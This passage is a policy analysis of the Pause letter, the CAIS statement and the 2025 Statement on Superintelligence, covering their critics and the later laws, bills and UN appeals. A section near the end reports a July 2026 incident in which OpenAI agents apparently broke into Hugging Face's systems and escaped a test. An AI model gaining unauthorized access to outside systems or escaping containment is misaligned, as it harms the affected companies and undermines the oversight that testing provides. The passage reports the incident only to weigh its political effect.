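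He adds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which nobody may sell until independent experts have approved them. He also concedes that people who work for a frontier company may belong to either camp. For employees who feared reprisals, he offered to hold their signatures until an agreed number of colleagues had signed too.

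The replies to his post show that people divide less neatly than he suggests. An OpenAI employee refused to sign because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. The employee also expected a prohibition to push development into secret, which would be terrible for safety, but urged any colleague who wanted to sign to do so. Another commenter, who had signed the CAIS statement, would happily have signed the 2025 statement if it had contained only the scientific condition. This commenter objected to requiring public buy-in because they thought free speech, immigration and free markets had survived because elites defended them against popular instinct.

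Neither of these people said they wanted to race. A third commenter complained that Tegmark had left out their position, which was to seek global coordination, prepare for a world without it, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post replying to Tegmark, presents that position as an alternative to the camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can work on one and support the other. The post warns that asking people which side they are on could drive away safety researchers at AI companies who might otherwise back a ban. Its author still thought most of them should sign.

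The best counterargument came from a commenter under that post, who said the plans do compete if following Plan 2 means building faster to stay ahead. This seems right about companies and much less so about individual researchers. A laboratory that trains ever stronger models is speeding up the race whatever its staff privately hope, so Tegmark's division fits laboratories well. But a missing signature is weak evidence of what a particular person believes.

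### Marketing and celebrity

Some critics saw the CAIS statement as advertising. In their view, warning that AI might end the world makes it sound very powerful to investors and customers, encourages governments to seek advice from the companies that build it, and draws attention away from harms those companies' products already cause. FLI had faced a similar charge over the Pause letter, and answered in its FAQ that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was a real prospect and the stated goal of many laboratories.

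The criticism is partly convincing when applied to the executives. They gained a reputation for candour and gave up nothing, and when Tegmark later offered the US chief executives a statement that included a demand, they declined to sign. But it doesn't explain the other signatures well. Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio and Russell had already signed the Pause letter. Whether extinction is a real risk also does not depend on who profits from mentioning it. At most, the criticism justifies giving the executives' signatures less weight than those of scientists with nothing to sell.

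The worry about the 2025 Statement is that some signatories have no relevant expertise. Prince Harry's opinion doesn't help us judge whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and famous signatories can draw attention away from better-informed ones. Struckman and Kupiec saw this happen in 2023, when Musk and Tegmark got the attention and almost nobody asked the other experts why they had signed.

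FLI recruited experts as well as celebrities. Its list at launch included five Nobel laureates and, according to CAIS, the two most cited scientists of all time. The Statement also makes public support one of its conditions, and on that question an actor or a priest has as much standing as a computer scientist. The signatures of Bannon and Rice are decent evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but they are no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. The criticism of the celebrity signatures is fair whenever somebody cites the number or fame of the signatories as evidence of that danger.

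### The MisAnthropic Statement

In 2023 Hendrycks's organisation put Amodei's name near the top of its list of signatories. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Hendrycks signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI signed it too. It accuses the company of racing to be first to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The marketing criticism of 2023 was now coming from the people who had organised the CAIS statement.

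The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" the coalition. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS organised it, and the statement's website gives CAIS email addresses for enquiries. According to Constantin, CAIS's more specific charges are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

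Anthropic had defended its record two months earlier, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company told City AM that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, and which CAIS accuses it of weakening.

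The organisers' 2023 alliance had clearly broken up, but it is less clear that the scientists had fallen out with the company. The law professor Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed both the CAIS statement and the Statement on Superintelligence, but none of the ten people in the table appears on the new list, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The new coalition also extends beyond Tegmark's Camp B, since Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed as well.

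## What happened after each document

Governments and AI companies have done a lot about AI risk since March 2023, but timing alone is weak evidence that any of these documents influenced them, because the release of ChatGPT is usually an equally good explanation. A citation in a law or speech shows that somebody in power had read the document and found it useful, though politicians like to quote experts in support of things they already wanted to do. Shared distinctive wording or structure suggests influence without proving it.

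### The Pause letter

No laboratory paused. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where to stop. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the company may have met part of the demand by accident, but it kept building on GPT-4. Google more clearly did not pause. In May it announced that it was already training Gemini, which it released that December as a rival to GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta both released new models in July, but neither was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so the letter probably did not cover them. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* later described the pause as "largely ignored".

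The companies did promise some of the other things the letter called for, though only the timing connects their promises to it. In July 2023 seven of them promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release and would develop watermarks. On 19 September, three days before the six months ran out, Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy, which included a commitment to pause.

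Tegmark told The Guardian that same month that the letter had had more impact than he expected, and pointed to Senate hearings and the UK's plans for a global summit. Those also came after the letter, but that doesn't show that the letter caused them. A direct reply from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act is stronger evidence of its influence. In their own open letter, published in April 2023, they said they found parts of the Pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They called for a global summit and promised rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

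The letter's list of governance measures has fared better than its pause, at least in Europe.

| Request | European Union in 2026 | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated regulators** | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models | No federal regulator |
| **Tracking of powerful systems and computing resources** | Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; no register of large computing clusters | President Biden's 2023 order required reports on very large training runs and clusters; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
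| **Watermarking** | The AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content | No federal rule; a California law covers large providers |
| **Auditing and certification** | Developers of the largest models must test them and assess their risks, mostly by themselves | Voluntary federal testing; a bill for compulsory testing is in committee |
| **Liability** | New product liability rules covering software apply from 9 December; the Commission dropped a separate AI liability law in 2025 | Ordinary state law on negligence and defective products |
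| **Public money for safety research** | Part of general research funding | Small grant programmes |

The letter deserves less credit for the European column than the dates suggest, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the letter. The letter plausibly influenced the rules for general-purpose models, which were added during the parliamentary work of 2023, since the people writing those rules had cited it. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a little below what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's training, so the Act and the letter cover roughly the same class of system. But the Act lets developers above the threshold continue training, while requiring them to test, report and manage risks.

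The US Congress has passed none of this. Republican senator Josh Hawley's compulsory testing bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year later, News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless measure" on AI's electricity costs. California has moved faster. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026).

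### The CAIS statement

The CAIS statement drew many more citations, perhaps because a single sentence is easy to quote. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said within a day of its release that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that experts had declared AI a threat to humanity on a par with nuclear war, a comparison close to the statement's own. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her State of the Union speech in September.

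The CAIS statement is most clearly connected to the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after CAIS published the statement, and quoted the statement in a speech the week before the summit opened. These links don't show that the statement caused the summit, since Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the European parliamentarians had asked for a summit in April. The statement probably helped Sunak justify putting extreme risks at the centre of the agenda, roughly as CAIS had hoped.

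At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction or agree to slow anything down. The subject did not stay a priority for long. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and by that October Axios judged that AI "doomers" had lost their foothold with US policymakers.

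Many researchers thought the warnings were harmful even if politicians listened, because talk of extinction would distract people from damage that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Nature* made this case in an editorial in June 2023. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk or stressed either its immediate harms or its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

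The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were considerably more worried about immediate harms than existential ones throughout. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, which assumes that a reader has a fixed amount of worry, so that more worry about one risk means less about another.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. They measured what people felt just after reading headlines, not what ministers worked on, and a reader can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can pass two laws. Someone could accept every result in the paper and still think the Bletchley summit crowded out discussion of bias. One law can cover both subjects, though. The AI Act, which the EU finished in the year after the CAIS statement, has rules on discrimination and surveillance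 as well as rules for very powerful models.

### The 2025 Statement and the Sanders-Casar bill

In March 2026, within five months of the 2025 Statement, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote both FLI documents, including the Pause letter's full demand and the Statement's call for a prohibition. They do not quote the CAIS statement, which would have been less useful for justifying a moratorium. The bill also works like a conditional prohibition, since construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy, one of which expressly ended the moratorium.

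Sanders went further in September, when he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed to ban superintelligence itself. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out two separate restrictions:

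- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models

The bill combines FLI's 2023 demand for a pause with its 2025 demand for a prohibition, but changes how each would end. The bill's pause would last until a condition is met, unlike FLI's, and its ban has no exit condition, unlike FLI's prohibition. The condition for ending the pause is much easier to meet than the one FLI set for lifting its prohibition, because a government can set up an agency and publish rules without persuading the world's scientists of anything.

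The bill also defines superintelligence more loosely than FLI does. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor in late 2026 could credibly argue that the best models already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. If that argument succeeded, a law aimed at a future technology would ban existing products. The result would depend largely on which humans the court used for comparison.

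Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

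The Associated Press reported that some employees of leading laboratories, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill. But the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safety laws, called for a "more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not impose a mandatory pause on its own companies without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect without one.

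As of December, the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a floor speech, but this had no legal effect because only the president can make such a declaration. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

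A Democratic majority improves the bill's chances of getting a hearing much more than its chances of becoming law. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, which can hold hearings on AI, but the bill went to a different committee. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the bill is unlikely to get that, since even some AI safety advocates find it too strong. It is more likely to be useful in the 2028 presidential campaign. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes the idea as gaining support among rising progressives, such as Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed.

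### A week at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, two days before Sanders and Casar unveiled their text, Finland and Norway launched a much milder appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published by the President of Finland, asks companies to accept compulsory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

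Reports disagree about how many countries supported the call. FLI counted 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 plus the European Commission. The official text of 21 September lists 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and von der Leyen for the Commission, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. Others could still join, so later counts could differ. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

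The leaders did not ask for a pause or a prohibition, or cite any of the three documents. Their requests resemble the governance measures in the Pause letter, such as audits, oversight and safety protocols, but many other people had proposed the same measures by 2026. This is therefore a weak case under the test for influence.

Two days later Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council and restated the warning they had signed in 2023. Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, and Altman that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both also made requests this time. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Neither asked the Council to stop AI development.

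President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to create new global governance. China's ambassador warned against rival technology blocs and promoted open-source models. An international agreement without the US and China would leave out the most important AI companies.

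Roll Call wrote that week of "industry and government calls for a pause", which makes the support sound firmer than it was. According to the findings of Sanders's March bill, Amodei and Hassabis had said in 2026 that they would favour slowing or pausing if others did the same. *Pacing the Frontier*, from laboratory employees, called for governments to build the means to slow down later. Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, came closer to demanding immediate action when he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, until research had made it safe. Of these, only Sanders and Casar had written a compulsory pause into a bill.

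### Did the statements matter, or the incident?

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a simpler explanation for the burst of activity in September. Politicians cited this kind of event far more than any open letter. The Finnish and Norwegian text refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Sanders and Casar announced their bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). They described the agents' behaviour in detail and accused companies of ignoring their own promises to stop if AI became unsafe, but did not mention FLI's Statement.

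The timing also suggests that the incident contributed more than the 2025 Statement to what followed. In the nine months before the incident, the Statement had only been quoted in a bill about data centres. Within about ten weeks after the incident, there was a bill to ban superintelligence, an appeal from 20 countries and a Security Council meeting with the heads of two AI companies.

But the more obvious remedy for an escape from a test is better testing, which Finland and Norway proposed, rather than a ban on superintelligence. Sanders had quoted FLI's call for a prohibition in March, months before the incident, and on 15 September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that FLI lists among its projects. So the incident probably explains why politicians acted when they did, and FLI's campaign helps explain why Sanders asked for a ban. It is unclear whether he would have proposed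 one anyway. He had been campaigning against the AI companies since at least October 2025, largely over jobs.

### FLI's more specific demands

In March 2026, FLI moved to fill in the gaps in its Statement before politicians did, joining unions, religious groups and campaigners of the left and right in publishing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration's 33 principles range from keeping humans in charge to labelling bots and making executives criminally liable for some serious harms. Bannon, Rice, Bengio and Russell endorsed it, as they had the 2025 Statement. FLI was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, a sign that it now cared at least as much about voters as about experts.

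By the autumn its demands read more like legislation. In response to the UN meetings, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to:

- require a licence before companies develop or release a system, with a guarantee that it is safe and controllable
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant
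- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement"
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets

These measures address several gaps in the 2025 Statement. They call for government action and provide a way to enforce the rules, since even a country with no AI laboratories can bar a company from selling there. Licensing and liability revive ideas from the Pause letter's list.

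The halt to recursive self-improvement matters most for the comparison because it changes the trigger again. FLI's two earlier triggers depended on how capable a system was, while this one is a research method that companies were already pursuing. An inspector could look for it without predicting how capable the resulting model would be. Drawing the line would still be difficult, since a researcher who uses AI to fix a bug in training code is, in a small way, using AI to improve AI.

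A few days later, *We must pressure AI companies*, by FLI's policy director (Brakel, 2026), backed Türk's call to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". It also asked countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. Its condition for lifting the limit keeps the 2025 Statement's scientific requirement but leaves out public buy-in.
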